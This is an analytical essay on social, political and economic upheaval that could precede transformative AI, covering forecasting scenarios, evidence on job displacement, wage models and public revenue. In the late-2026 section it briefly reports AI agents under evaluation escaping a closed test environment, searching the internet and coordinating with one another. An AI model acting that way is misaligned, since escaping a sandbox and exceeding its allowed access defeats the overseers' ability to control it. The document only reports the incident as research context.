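# Social and Political Upheaval before Advanced AI, and Whether Preparing for It Is Justified

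## What could change before advanced AI arrives

Transformative AI, loosely called "advanced AI", is artificial intelligence that would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Experts differ by decades about when it will arrive, and society will change in the meantime. Automation could destroy jobs faster than people find new ones. Political violence could spread, states could go to war, or a pandemic could use up money that governments would need later. AI would cause some of these changes and have no part in others, but any of them could alter who governs, whom people trust and how well institutions work by the time advanced AI arrives. This raises the questions of which upheavals are likely, how they would come about, and whether uncertainty about them gives anyone a reason to prepare.

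### Terms

The term "transformative AI" goes back to Holden Karnofsky of the foundation Open Philanthropy, who defined it in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters have since tried to make that measurable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, mentions two common measures: a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, and the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive work. Definitions also differ on when AI becomes transformative. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, quotes one from the forecasting institute Epoch under which AI counts as transformative if it would bring about such a change once widely deployed. A system could therefore meet Epoch's definition as soon as its developers finish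 it, before it has caused the change in society that Karnofsky's definition requires.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its capability, as a system that can do nearly all the mental work a skilled human can. It could exist inside one company's data centre while courts, farms and schools carry on as before. AI could also transform society without being general. Convergence Analysis gives two examples: a totalitarian state that uses AI to defeat its rivals, and mass unemployment after AI automates a large fraction of current tasks. An upheaval before AGI therefore does not always come before transformative AI, since unemployment on that scale might precede AGI and still be part of transformative AI's arrival.

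An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing AI research. Each improvement makes the automated researchers better, so the next improvement comes sooner. Sarma and colleagues summarise a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which even partial automation of research has this effect. In that model, under a wide range of assumptions, AI may go from speeding up research a little to being able to fully replace human researchers in a few years rather than decades.

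Disruption is large or painful change that a society can still absorb. Destabilisation is change that leaves an economic, political or social system markedly less able to absorb further shocks or to settle conflicts by its normal rules. The distinction can be hard to apply. For example, in a deep recession, millions of people might lose income and voters might remove the government at the next election. Most people would call this upheaval, and by these definitions it is disruption, because voters acted on their grievance through the normal procedure. But if the old government borrowed so heavily during the recession that the new one cannot pay for the next bank rescue, the recession counts as destabilising, because it left the economy more fragile even though the political system came through intact.

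The Great Depression destabilised Germany but not the United States, though both countries held elections when it began. American voters replaced Herbert Hoover with Franklin Roosevelt in 1932, and the next election took place on time. In Germany, the Nazi party became the largest in parliament that same year, Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and by July his government had outlawed every other party. The difference was whether the new government preserved competitive elections. The amount of hardship a shock causes is therefore a poor guide to whether it destabilises a country, and the political effect may take months or years to become clear.

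### Three kinds of cause

AI systems that fall well short of AGI can cause upheaval directly. They can put people out of work by taking over their tasks, fill public debate with propaganda, or break into computer networks. These harms require a working system and usually someone to use it, so the damage cannot go far beyond what the technology can already do.

Expectations about advanced AI can cause upheaval before any such system exists. Governments may race to build AGI if they believe it will decide who dominates the world, investors may pour money into the industry and then pull it out, and frightened citizens may turn against companies or politicians. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan described a small example in a keynote lecture in July 2026, which his newsletter AI as Normal Technology published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He said that many people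 in Silicon Valley have chosen to build wealth as quickly as possible before their skills become irrelevant, and that they joke about a "permanent underclass" for those who fail to. Their forecast may be wrong, but they are already rearranging their lives around it.

Shocks unrelated to AI, such as a pandemic, a war over territory, or an earthquake under a cluster of laboratories, can also shape its arrival. The longer AI takes to arrive, the more likely such a shock is to come first. If an event has the same independent probability *p* every year, the chance of at least one such event in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*. At an illustrative 2% a year, that is about 10% over five years and about 33% over twenty. A person who expects AI to develop slowly should therefore expect more unrelated trouble before it arrives, although slow development may make AI's own effects gentler.

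Real events will mix these causes. If share prices collapse because a costly new model disappoints, expectations will have caused the boom and an actual system will have ended it. A war with old territorial roots may start earlier because one side fears the other's AI programme. It is still useful to distinguish the causes, because evidence about one is often of little use in judging another. A study showing that AI has eliminated few jobs so far would not show whether fear of losing jobs has already changed how people vote.

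### Kokotajlo's list of possibilities

In *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (2020), the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo made an early attempt to list changes that could come before AGI. He complained that people reasoning about AGI imagine it appearing in a world basically like the present, even though almost everyone agrees that the world will be importantly different by then. One remedy is to reason so abstractly that no surprise can upset the conclusion. Kokotajlo instead chose to list particular things that might happen and check one's reasoning against them.

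Kokotajlo gathered entries by brainstorming, asking other people, searching the web and reading Wikipedia's list of emerging technologies, the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions and lists of projects at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He included anything that seemed plausible and probably relevant to AI safety or policy, though he guessed at both, spent little time on each item and kept doubtful ones. The resulting list has 47 entries, including cheap energy, new forms of addiction, civil war in a major country and a world government. It covers all three kinds of cause. Early AI would bring automation of labour and stronger tools of persuasion, while expectations about AI would lead to a national rush for AGI, with governments starting megaprojects. Other entries, such as a global pandemic or a volcanic eruption that cuts the world's harvest, would be unrelated to either.

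Letters after each title mark what the change might affect: timelines to AI, technical safety, policy, miscellaneous matters, or "chaos", meaning how chaotic the world is. Kokotajlo gives two reasons for tracking chaos. A more chaotic world makes flexible long-term strategies more valuable relative to those that depend on specific predictions, which is already an argument about preparation. It also makes wars, new ideologies and shifts in the balance of power more likely. The chaos label does little to distinguish the entries, since 36 of the 47 carry it. The entry on new social movements and ideological shifts lacks it, even though Kokotajlo thought these might raise the probability of revolution or world war. He called the list a brainstorm and warned readers to keep their expectations low.

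Kokotajlo and Asya Bergal also built a button that generates a random future. The user gives each entry a probability of happening in a strategically relevant way before advanced AI. The program then draws each entry separately at its given probability and prints the ones that come up. This is meant to avoid a habit Kokotajlo has seen in scenario writers, who start from a feature that interests them, such as an AI takeover, and then invent a history that seems to fit. He also doubted that people can sample randomly from their own beliefs just by trying. At least once, the generated futures looked so crazy that he decided his probabilities were too high.

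Some arithmetic shows why the exercise bears on his complaint. Suppose each of the 47 entries has only a 10% probability. If they are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.9^47, or about 0.7%, and on average 4.7 of them happen. On those numbers, it makes little sense to imagine AGI arriving in a present-day world, even though each change is unlikely. But this result depends heavily on independence. If the entries were perfectly correlated, so that either all or none happened, the average would still be 4.7, but the chance of an unchanged world would be 90%.

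Kokotajlo said the major limitation is that the button does not account for correlations between events, so the user has to, for example by discarding a future that looks silly. His workaround is to proceed in five-year steps. The user enters probabilities for the next five years, draws a future, revises all the probabilities based on the result, and draws again. An economic collapse in one period can then raise the odds of war in the next, but correlations within the same five years are still left out. A separate random number determines whether AGI arrives in a given year. In one trajectory he produced this way, about ten million Americans lost driving jobs by 2025, a strong movement to ban or restrict AI followed, and AGI arrived in 2029. The job losses did not happen, but this counts little against the method, which was never meant to forecast.

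Kokotajlo's premise is weaker than he first made it sound. When a reader objected that the world might look much the same in the ways that matter, he conceded that he may have been overconfident and had generalised from people he had talked to. He also said he set a fairly low bar for strategic relevance. His list is therefore good evidence that many different things could happen first, but hardly any evidence of how likely or how large they are. It also omits the order in which the changes would come, which depends on how much time there is before advanced AI arrives.

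### Whether society will have time to change first

In December 2025, Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *The first type of transformative AI?*, on the order in which developments might come. The paper sketches three paths, as illustrations rather than forecasts.

On the "silent intelligence explosion" path, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off a rapid intelligence explosion, and the world suddenly faces superintelligent, possibly hostile agents. AGI then arrives in a world much like today's, with its main institutions little changed. In that case, preparing for earlier social upheaval would be mostly wasted effort, and work on making AI systems safe would matter a great deal.

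The "turbocharged economy" path begins with AI systems carrying out increasingly ambitious tasks across many industries. Economic growth speeds up, a few people become enormously rich, and large numbers lose their jobs. Research also accelerates, though it still needs humans, and social structures change faster than ever before. An intelligence explosion begins in earnest only later, when AI is a far bigger political issue and quite different groups may hold power. Forethought thinks this could go well or badly. Society might be richer, more experienced with AI agents and more willing to pay for safety, or it might be in turmoil, with a growing unemployed class and small elites making the main decisions out of public view.

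On the "epistemics first" path, AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. Companies build it into search, social platforms and organisations until it works in the background, and it increasingly determines what people see and trust. Honest and accurate systems could help governments understand their situation better than anyone can now and avoid gross errors, but misleading ones would leave the public less well informed when facing every later problem.

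Forethought doubts the silent path for three reasons. First, today's systems already seem close to the kinds that could drive important changes. Second, technological progress rarely makes large jumps, so systems somewhat short of AGI should be able to change a good deal. Third, although new technology often spreads slowly, people can take it up quickly once it passes a certain level of quality. The second reason is the weakest, because an intelligence explosion is supposed to be such a jump. Anyone convinced that AI research will feed back into AI capability will give little weight to the history of technologies that lacked this feedback. Evidence can settle only the claim about today's systems, which people can check year by year.

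Anyone who expects the silent path has to explain why AI good enough to do AI research would change so little else first. The best explanation is that AI progresses quickly in the laboratory but is adopted slowly outside it. A company that develops a model can use it on its own research at once, without having to persuade customers or satisfy a regulator. A hospital or a ministry has to change its procedures, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. If it takes three years to reach AGI and fifteen for society to adapt, AGI will arrive when society has hardly begun to adjust. Forethought calls the belief behind this scenario "rapid AGI".

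Forethought pairs the belief that the silent path is the likely one with a belief about leverage. People who worry about AI now could do unusually much good on that path, because few others would be paying attention, the stakes would be extreme and the background would be fairly predictable. That may be a sound reason to choose to work on the silent path, but it doesn't make the path more likely, and the two beliefs are easy to confuse. Forethought replies that such people often seem badly placed to help in silent scenarios, and that early transitions may offer more leverage than later ones.

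None of these paths comes with a probability estimate, and Forethought says it has more confidence in the importance of the question than in its tentative answers. It leans towards expecting early changes in how people make sense of the world. The paths could also overlap. For example, a country might have AI-driven layoffs and AI-run news feeds in the same year.

### The gap between capability and social effect

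Much of the dispute is about how long a capability takes to change society. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. A capability first exists when some system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. It is deployed when people have put it into widely used products and workflows. Societal transformation begins when it measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states at a significant scale. Computer scientists usually forecast capability and economists usually forecast transformation, so a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

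Electricity shows how wide the gap can be. According to studies that Sarma and colleagues cite, productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first factories adopted electric power. In his keynote, Narayanan explained why the change took about forty years. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove every machine through gears and belts. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric generator and gained little. The gains came when they realised that each machine could have its own power and rebuilt the factory around the assembly line, which also required new labour laws and new ways of training and hiring workers.

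AI researchers seem to expect a long gap between machines being able to do all human work and actually doing it, though the evidence is shaky. In a 2023 survey, their median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and their median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of this 69-year difference to wording, and nobody has a track record in forecasts of this kind.

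AI may also take effect faster than electricity did. Companies deliver software over the internet almost instantly, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. A sufficiently capable system might even help deploy itself by rewriting the procedures that slowed its adoption. Sarma and colleagues point out that dangerous capabilities can have consequences before widespread deployment, since a single group with a strong hacking tool would be enough to cause them. Expectations about AI can have effects before the capability even exists. The forty-year timeline of factory electrification is therefore a fair guide to how soon AI might affect productivity, but a poor guide to how soon it might lead to fear, investment or sabotage.

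### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor have made the most developed case that change will be slow, first in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The word "normal" is misleading, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. They use it to reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had to explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

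In a keynote published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan describes the mechanism in four steps. Capabilities improve, companies turn them into products, early users learn by trial and error how to work with the products, and finally organisations and whole industries rearrange themselves around the technology. Narayanan claims that this last step, adaptation, takes decades and has not really started even in software engineering, where workers took up AI early.

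Narayanan uses programming to show how a large gain in one task can become a small gain in a whole job. He divides the work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility. Writing code was perhaps a third of the work. If AI makes that third ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job takes 2/3 + 1/30, or 70%, of the former time, and output per person rises by about 43%. Even instant code would raise it by only 50%. Narayanan thinks the other parts are, if anything, growing. The calculation holds only if AI doesn't speed up those parts, so anyone who expects agents to take over planning and testing as well will reject it.

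Unreliability also slows the adoption of AI agents. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks may succeed on the same 70% every time, so a firm can safely hand those tasks over. Or it may fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. Both agents would get the same score on ordinary benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems. Narayanan's team measured reliability, meaning consistency and related qualities, in models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy had risen sharply over that period, but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

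Narayanan says the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. The normal-technology view is closer to the silent path than either side usually admits, since both expect society to absorb AI slowly. They disagree about whether capability can advance rapidly in the meantime and then make that slowness irrelevant. Narayanan thinks it can't, because self-improvement would mostly speed up work that a computer can check, creativity is hard even to test, and the remaining obstacles lie outside the laboratory. New medical treatments, for example, often need trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years. In *at a glance*, an index of their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor summarize one as claiming that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. That is a good response to promises of quick cures,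 but it is less reassuring about harm because an attacker does not have to run a clinical trial.

The latest statement of the "normal technology" view, from November 2026, allows for more disruption than the name suggests. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and repeat that human and organisational change will set the pace more than progress in capabilities. But they also write of a "turbulent period", say that institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose, and want resilience to become central to managing AI risk. On this account, change is slow enough for society to absorb if institutions use the time, but there is no guarantee that they will. The industrial revolution took generations, and its early stages still brought misery to the cities.

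*The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, describes five scenarios ranging from a plateau in AI progress to an intelligence explosion, and concludes that none of them is business as usual. CFG says that even wide use of existing AI can change the nature of work and reshape cultural institutions, and that many people underestimate how much resistance this could meet. In one ending of the plateau scenario, freely available models contribute to a wave of ransomware attacks, and protests follow in major capitals. CFG picked its scenarios partly to provoke thought, so they show that upheaval without AGI is conceivable, not that it is likely.

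### Where AI stood in late 2026

By late 2026, AI systems had made rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, but Kapoor and colleagues saw a widening gap between those tasks and open-ended work. In a test of two cases that summer, they had frontier agents write AI research papers, and expert reviewers rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve. In July, in the Hugging Face incident, AI agents under evaluation got out of a closed test environment, searched the internet for solutions and coordinated with one another. Opinions differed widely on what these developments amounted to. Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, introduced the AI entrepreneur Kaplan as someone who has at times argued that something like AGI may already be here. The philosopher Dan Williams told Mounk, in *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, that society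 is only in the early stages of a revolution at least as large as the industrial one and much faster. These opinions are compatible, because Kaplan's is about capability and Williams's is about society.

Fear of AI had already reached politics. In September a 27-year-old researcher, Jacob Coxon, left the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes the frenzied debate and political scrambling that followed, and calls it odd that a junior employee set it off with claims that others had made for years. It suggests the posts may have been a final straw for a public already uneasy about the speed of AI and its effects on daily life. If so, people were reacting partly to systems already in use and partly to what they expected to come. The episode also counts against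 one premise of the silent path, that the challenges of AI would get little attention from anyone else before AGI arrived.

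## Economic shocks: jobs, wages, public revenue and investment

Seven in ten Americans think AI will make it harder for people to find work, according to *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse*, a May 2026 Economist editorial in the Hindustan Times. Job loss is only one way AI could damage an economy before advanced AI arrives. Wages could fall behind output for people who keep their jobs, and governments that depend on taxing work could run short of money. Investors could also decide they have overpaid for AI, which could cause a recession even if AI had replaced no workers.

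### When new tasks make up for lost ones

Economists often study automation with a task model that Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo developed in the late 2010s. In this model, firms give each production task to workers or machines, whichever is cheaper. When machines take over a task, workers lose the income from it, which is called the displacement effect. Production also becomes cheaper, so people buy more and firms need more workers for the tasks that machines still can't do. This is the productivity effect. Technology can also create new tasks for people, which is called the reinstatement effect.

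Total wages equal output multiplied by labour's share of it. Suppose an economy has 100 equally valuable tasks, and workers do 60 of them and receive 60% of output. If machines take over six of those tasks, labour's share falls to 54%, and total wages fall unless output rises by at least 11%. If machines do the six tasks 30% more cheaply, the immediate saving is 30% of 6% of costs, or just under 2% of output. The rest of the increase has to come from new investment or new tasks. If three new tasks that people do best replace three old ones that machines did, labour's share recovers to 57%, and output only has to rise by about 5% to keep total wages from falling.

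In this model, the most worrying technology is therefore mediocre automation, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so". It is just cheap enough for a firm to replace its workers with it, but it adds little to output. Highly productive automation at least makes other goods and services cheaper.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that automation reduced American labour demand by about 0.5% a year between 1947 and 1987, and that new tasks raised it by about as much. Between 1987 and 2017, automation reduced it by 0.7% a year and new tasks restored only half of that. They inferred both effects from changes in labour's share of income within industries rather than by counting tasks, so some of the decline they attributed to automation may have other causes, such as weaker unions.

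In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) doubts that AI will leave people enough new tasks to move to. He argues that industrial machines took over manual work that humans were never especially good at, so workers could move up to jobs that required more thinking. AI competes for those jobs too, and there may be no more demanding ones for workers to move up to. One reply is that people don't need to be better than machines to stay employed. As long as computing power is scarce, firms will use it where it is most valuable and hire people for the rest. This is a good reason to expect some work to remain, but that work may not pay well.

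### How fast people find new work

Many economists worry less about where the economy will end up than about how painful the transition will be, as Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* reported. That pain depends largely on the share of workers who lose their jobs to AI each year and how long they take to find another. Multiplying the two gives the extra unemployment at any one time.

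The RAND paper *Tax Policy Options to Promote Employment and Mitigate Federal Revenue Impacts* (2026) cites estimates that AI could displace 10 to 15% of labour hours over 10 to 15 years, or about 1% a year. If those hours are whole jobs and people need six months to find new ones, unemployment rises by half a percentage point. Goldman Sachs researchers expect the same increase during the transition, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*. But if a similar share of workers, 12%, lost their jobs within three years and needed eighteen months to find others, unemployment would rise by six points. The American rate would go from a little over 4% to about 10%, the lower end of the 10 to 20% that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned of.

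Slow displacement would be hard to notice in national figures. About two million Americans are laid off in a typical month, according to Hindustan Times. Displacement at the pace in the RAND paper, 1% of the workforce a year, would add about 1.7 million job losses annually, which is less than one month's lay-offs.

Faster displacement could also lengthen job searches, because more people with the same skills would be looking for work at the same time. Finding a new job may not restore a person's income. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that experienced workers who left struggling firms in Pennsylvania in the 1980s had long-term earnings losses of about 25%. Job losses also arrive unevenly. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that routine jobs in the United States disappeared mostly in and around recessions, when firms were already cutting staff.

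Most American states pay unemployment benefit for up to 26 weeks. A country with that system can absorb large numbers of people spending six months looking for work, since they can mostly keep paying their rent and debts. If millions of them needed two years, they would use up their benefits and savings, and their landlords and lenders would start to lose money too. Job losses would then be destabilising, because the next recession would hit households and banks with no reserves left to absorb it.

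### What the employment figures show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, presents the best-known evidence that AI is already putting people out of work. The study uses records from ADP, which processes pay for millions of American workers. It ranks occupations by exposure to AI and follows employment in each age group from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development, employment fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, even after adjusting for shocks that affected whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

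A revised version with more data appeared in August 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab put the gap for young workers at 19%, under a headline that began "No Widespread Displacement". The gap is relative, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. If employment in the comparison group grew by 10%, for example, a 19% gap would leave the exposed group 11% below where it started. Firms can also produce the gap by hiring fewer beginners, without laying anyone off.

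Broader figures look milder. Parker, in *AI Job Losses Show Up in Federal Data*, reported that employment in 18 occupations the US Bureau of Labor Statistics had identified as highly exposed to AI fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, quotes Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, as seeing no "significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". The headline exaggerates the conflict, because McCrory was describing the present, whereas Amodei, the CEO, said in 2025 that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level office jobs within five years.

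A large employment shortfall among young workers can have almost no effect on total employment. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 hold 8% of all jobs and a fifth of them work in the occupations most exposed to AI. That fifth makes up 1.6% of employment, so a 19% shortfall among them is 0.3% of all jobs, even if none of them finds work elsewhere. An ordinary year's job growth can hide a loss of that size. It would still matter a great deal to the people affected, and possibly to firms, which could lack experienced staff in ten years because too few young workers were trained.

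None of these figures establishes that AI caused the losses. *Canaries* adjusts for shocks that hit everyone in a firm, but a shock that hit junior programmers across many firms would look just like an effect of AI. Such a shock could have come from the steep rise in interest rates from 2022, cutbacks at technology companies that had hired heavily in the pandemic, or a change in American tax law that made software development more expensive. The Bureau's comparison between occupations doesn't separate AI from these causes either. Stable total employment is equally weak evidence that AI is harmless, because jobs in data-centre construction could be making up for jobs lost elsewhere. A more convincing test would compare similar firms that adopted AI at different times for reasons unrelated to how well they were doing.

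### When wages fall behind output

Employment can stay high while wages fall. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh extended the task model to study when this would happen. They rank tasks by complexity and let machines take over increasingly complex ones. Wages then depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. Automation pushes wages down because more workers compete for the remaining tasks, but wages rise when companies build more machines, because production still needs those human tasks and they become more valuable.

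Korinek and Suh find that wages may rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines. If human abilities have a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse, because no employer will pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work. Wages can fall even before that if automation spreads faster than companies can build machines. They simulate AGI arriving within 20 years and within five, and in both cases output grows faster than under business as usual, but wages eventually collapse. These results are conditional, not forecasts, and much depends on whether the complexity of human work has an upper limit, which nobody knows how to measure.

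Workers could also become poorer without any cut in pay if AI companies outbid households for energy and land. Goldman Sachs expects data centres' share of American peak electricity demand to rise from 4.1% in 2025 to 8.5% in 2027, according to Hindustan Times.

The sceptical case rests on economies' long record of adjusting to new technology. The Hindustan Times editorial points out that employment in rich countries is near its all-time high, and that technological progress has never in modern history reduced the overall demand for human labour. ITIF (2026), a Washington technology think tank, adds that labour's share of American income mostly stayed between 57 and 64% from the 1950s to 2023, even as computers and the internet arrived. Many people wrongly predicted mass unemployment during those decades.

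The usual reply is to cite "Engels' pause", a term the economic historian Robert Allen introduced in 2009. Friedrich Engels described the misery of English workers in 1845, at the end of a long period in which they had gained little from industrialisation. In the estimates Allen used, British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen argues that the new machinery increased the demand for capital, so profits rose first, and wages caught up once those profits had paid for enough factories. His explanation resembles the race in Korinek and Suh's model.

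Economic historians now play down the size of the pause in wage growth, as the editorial in Hindustan Times notes, and the estimates depend on uncertain records of prices and hours worked. But even a smaller pause would limit what the sceptical case can prove. Demand for labour held up throughout the industrial revolution, yet hardly anyone who was an adult in 1780 lived to see wages catch up. The record of adjustment is therefore good evidence against permanent mass unemployment but much weaker evidence against several bad decades. It is unclear whether an AI pause would last as long, since faster automation would make wages fall more steeply and faster investment would end the pause sooner.

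Britain had riots and mass protest movements during these decades but no revolution. Carvalho argues that advanced economies later built welfare states to fend off the threat of socialist revolution, and that owners of capital have also needed workers throughout history. He fears that capable AI and robots would end this dependence and remove elites' reason to pay for schools or benefits. On this argument, lagging wages become destabilising when workers can no longer gain anything by striking, because they have lost a normal way to regain their share. Carvalho presents this as an extreme outcome of human-level AI rather than a likely one, and it applies only partially to weaker systems.

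### The economists' statement of July 2026

On 13 July 2026, Brynjolfsson, Korinek, Ajay Agrawal and Tom Cunningham released a short statement called "We Must Act Now", whose three points Fortune (2026) reproduced. They wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could transform the economy more than the industrial revolution did, in far less time. They listed large-scale job displacement among the risks and major gains in living standards among the opportunities. They concluded that economists, governments and the heads of technology companies should start at once to study how such AI would affect the economy, and should set up suitable incentives, guardrails and institutions. Shivam noted in *Economists, tech leaders urge governments to prepare for AI job disruption* that the statement recommends no specific policies.

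The organisers' announcement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), reports that more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed the statement on release. Two days later the number was approaching 2,000. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) lists signatories from the political left, such as Paul Krugman, and from the right, such as Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen. Senior people from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI also signed, and they have an interest in the public believing that their products are powerful, but that interest can't explain why so many academics signed.

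Because the statement uses "may" and "could", people with very different forecasts could sign it, including someone who gives mass displacement a 5% chance. A month earlier, The Wall Street Journal had asked 16 leading economists about AI's net effect on jobs. Half expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The statement is therefore good evidence that prominent economists take a severe shock seriously, but weak evidence of how likely they think one is.

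Acemoglu, for example, may have signed without changing his earlier view. In 2023 he and Simon Johnson wrote that AI did not seem to be advancing enough to create mass joblessness and would more likely lower many people's wages. According to Shivam, he told The New York Times that the consequences could be highly disruptive if AI did to office work what industrial robots did to manufacturing, but much faster. His concern is the speed of the change, which the task model does not specify.

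### Public revenue when labour income falls

Governments that tax labour lose revenue when labour income falls. A state that gets 66% of its revenue from taxes on labour income would lose 6.6% of its revenue (0.66 × 10%) if that income fell by 10% while tax rates and all other revenue stayed the same. Its spending would also rise, because more people would claim benefits.

The 66% is an estimate for the US federal government in 2024. Bloomberg attributed it to RAND in a July 2026 feature, which 72news.ru summarised in *Bloomberg предрек крах мировых правительств из-за развития ИИ*. The abstract of RAND's earlier working paper, *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (2025), gives labour's share of revenue as 84%. RAND's later brief, *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, explains that the 84% counts payroll taxes and all individual income taxes, including those on dividends, interest,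 rent and capital gains. For labour alone the brief gives two-thirds, with 65% of revenue at risk if AI reduces the overall demand for human work. Bloomberg's figure therefore fits RAND's narrower count, which is the right one for this purpose. Brookings uses about three quarters, based on a congressional report. In the example above, the three shares give revenue losses of 6.6%, 7.5% and 8.4%, so the choice between them matters less than whether labour income really falls by a tenth.

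The effect on revenue also depends on whose income falls. The top 10% of American earners pay 76% of federal individual income taxes, which RAND puts at roughly a third of all federal revenue. If one in ten of them, or 1% of all earners, lost all their taxable income, federal revenue would fall by about 3%. The actual loss would be somewhat smaller, since many would still have investment income. Still, lawyers, analysts and software developers are among the workers RAND expects AI to hit hardest, so a modest number of lost jobs could have a large effect on the budget.

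RAND researchers simulated a 10% shock to employment under four extreme sets of conditions. The results depend on whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies can charge monopoly prices. If the companies can charge monopoly prices and the workers find new jobs, total revenue rises, because the workers still pay taxes and the companies' profits add to corporate tax. If the companies can charge monopoly prices but the workers don't find new jobs, labour taxes fall by 1.5% of GDP and business taxes rise by only 0.2% of GDP. Federal revenue is about 17% of GDP, so the net loss of 1.3% of GDP is nearly 8% of revenue.

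If AI is cheap instead, competition turns the savings into lower prices rather than profits. Customers gain, but falling prices make government debt harder to repay. A state that owes 100% of GDP would owe about 105% if prices fell by 5% and real output stayed the same. A central bank would presumably try to prevent this by lowering interest rates, though it might not fully succeed.

The growth AI brings could more than offset all these losses. Suppose a government taxes labour income at 25% and capital income at 15%, and labour receives 60% of output. Its average tax rate is 21%. If AI raises output by 20% and labour's share falls to 50%, the average rate drops to 20%, but revenue still rises by 14%. With the same growth, revenue would drop below its original level only if labour's share fell below 25%. ITIF makes a similar argument with American data and calls the fall in labour's share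 needed to reduce revenue close to implausible.

Most economists who have modelled the near future also expect revenue to rise. John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab project that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion to federal revenue by 2030, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) calculate that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the federal deficit by about 5% of GDP by 2036, but that longer lives, support for displaced workers, lower average tax rates and other effects of AI could offset more than half of that reduction. Greater inequality could also help the budget because high earners pay higher tax rates, as World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* points out.

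However, the comparison with today's revenue is too reassuring, because a government can get into financial trouble even while its revenue grows. In the example, revenue rises by 14% and output by 20%. If salaries for teachers and nurses keep pace with the economy, spending rises faster than revenue and the deficit widens. World Commerce Review notes that much American public spending has shown no trend relative to GDP for at least three decades, which suggests that governments let spending grow with the economy.

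Exposure also varies by country. Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world’s fiscal crunch*, another article from The Economist, estimates how a ten-percentage-point fall in labour's share of national income would affect public finances. Australia and South Korea, which tax capital relatively heavily, would fare fairly well. Italy's budget deficit could more than double as a share of GDP, and France and Germany would fare almost as badly. The effect on the United States would be smaller but still significant. The estimate assumes that spending stays constant relative to GDP, so a government willing to let public services grow more slowly than the economy would fare better.

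The American tax system also encourages automation that threatens its own revenue. An employer owes 7.65 cents of payroll tax for every dollar of wages below a cap, and nothing comparable for software. A worker on $60,000 therefore costs the firm $64,590. The firm saves money by replacing that worker with an AI system that costs $63,000, even though the system costs more than the worker's wage. Without the payroll tax, this so-so automation would not be profitable.

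A government that can borrow cheaply can get through a few years of lower revenue. The loss becomes destabilising if lenders doubt that the revenue will return and demand higher interest, because the government then has to cut benefits or raise taxes just when many people have lost their jobs. Those measures reduce spending and lead to more job losses. Most American states are less able than the federal government to borrow to cover a shortfall because their laws require balanced budgets.

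### A collapse of AI investment

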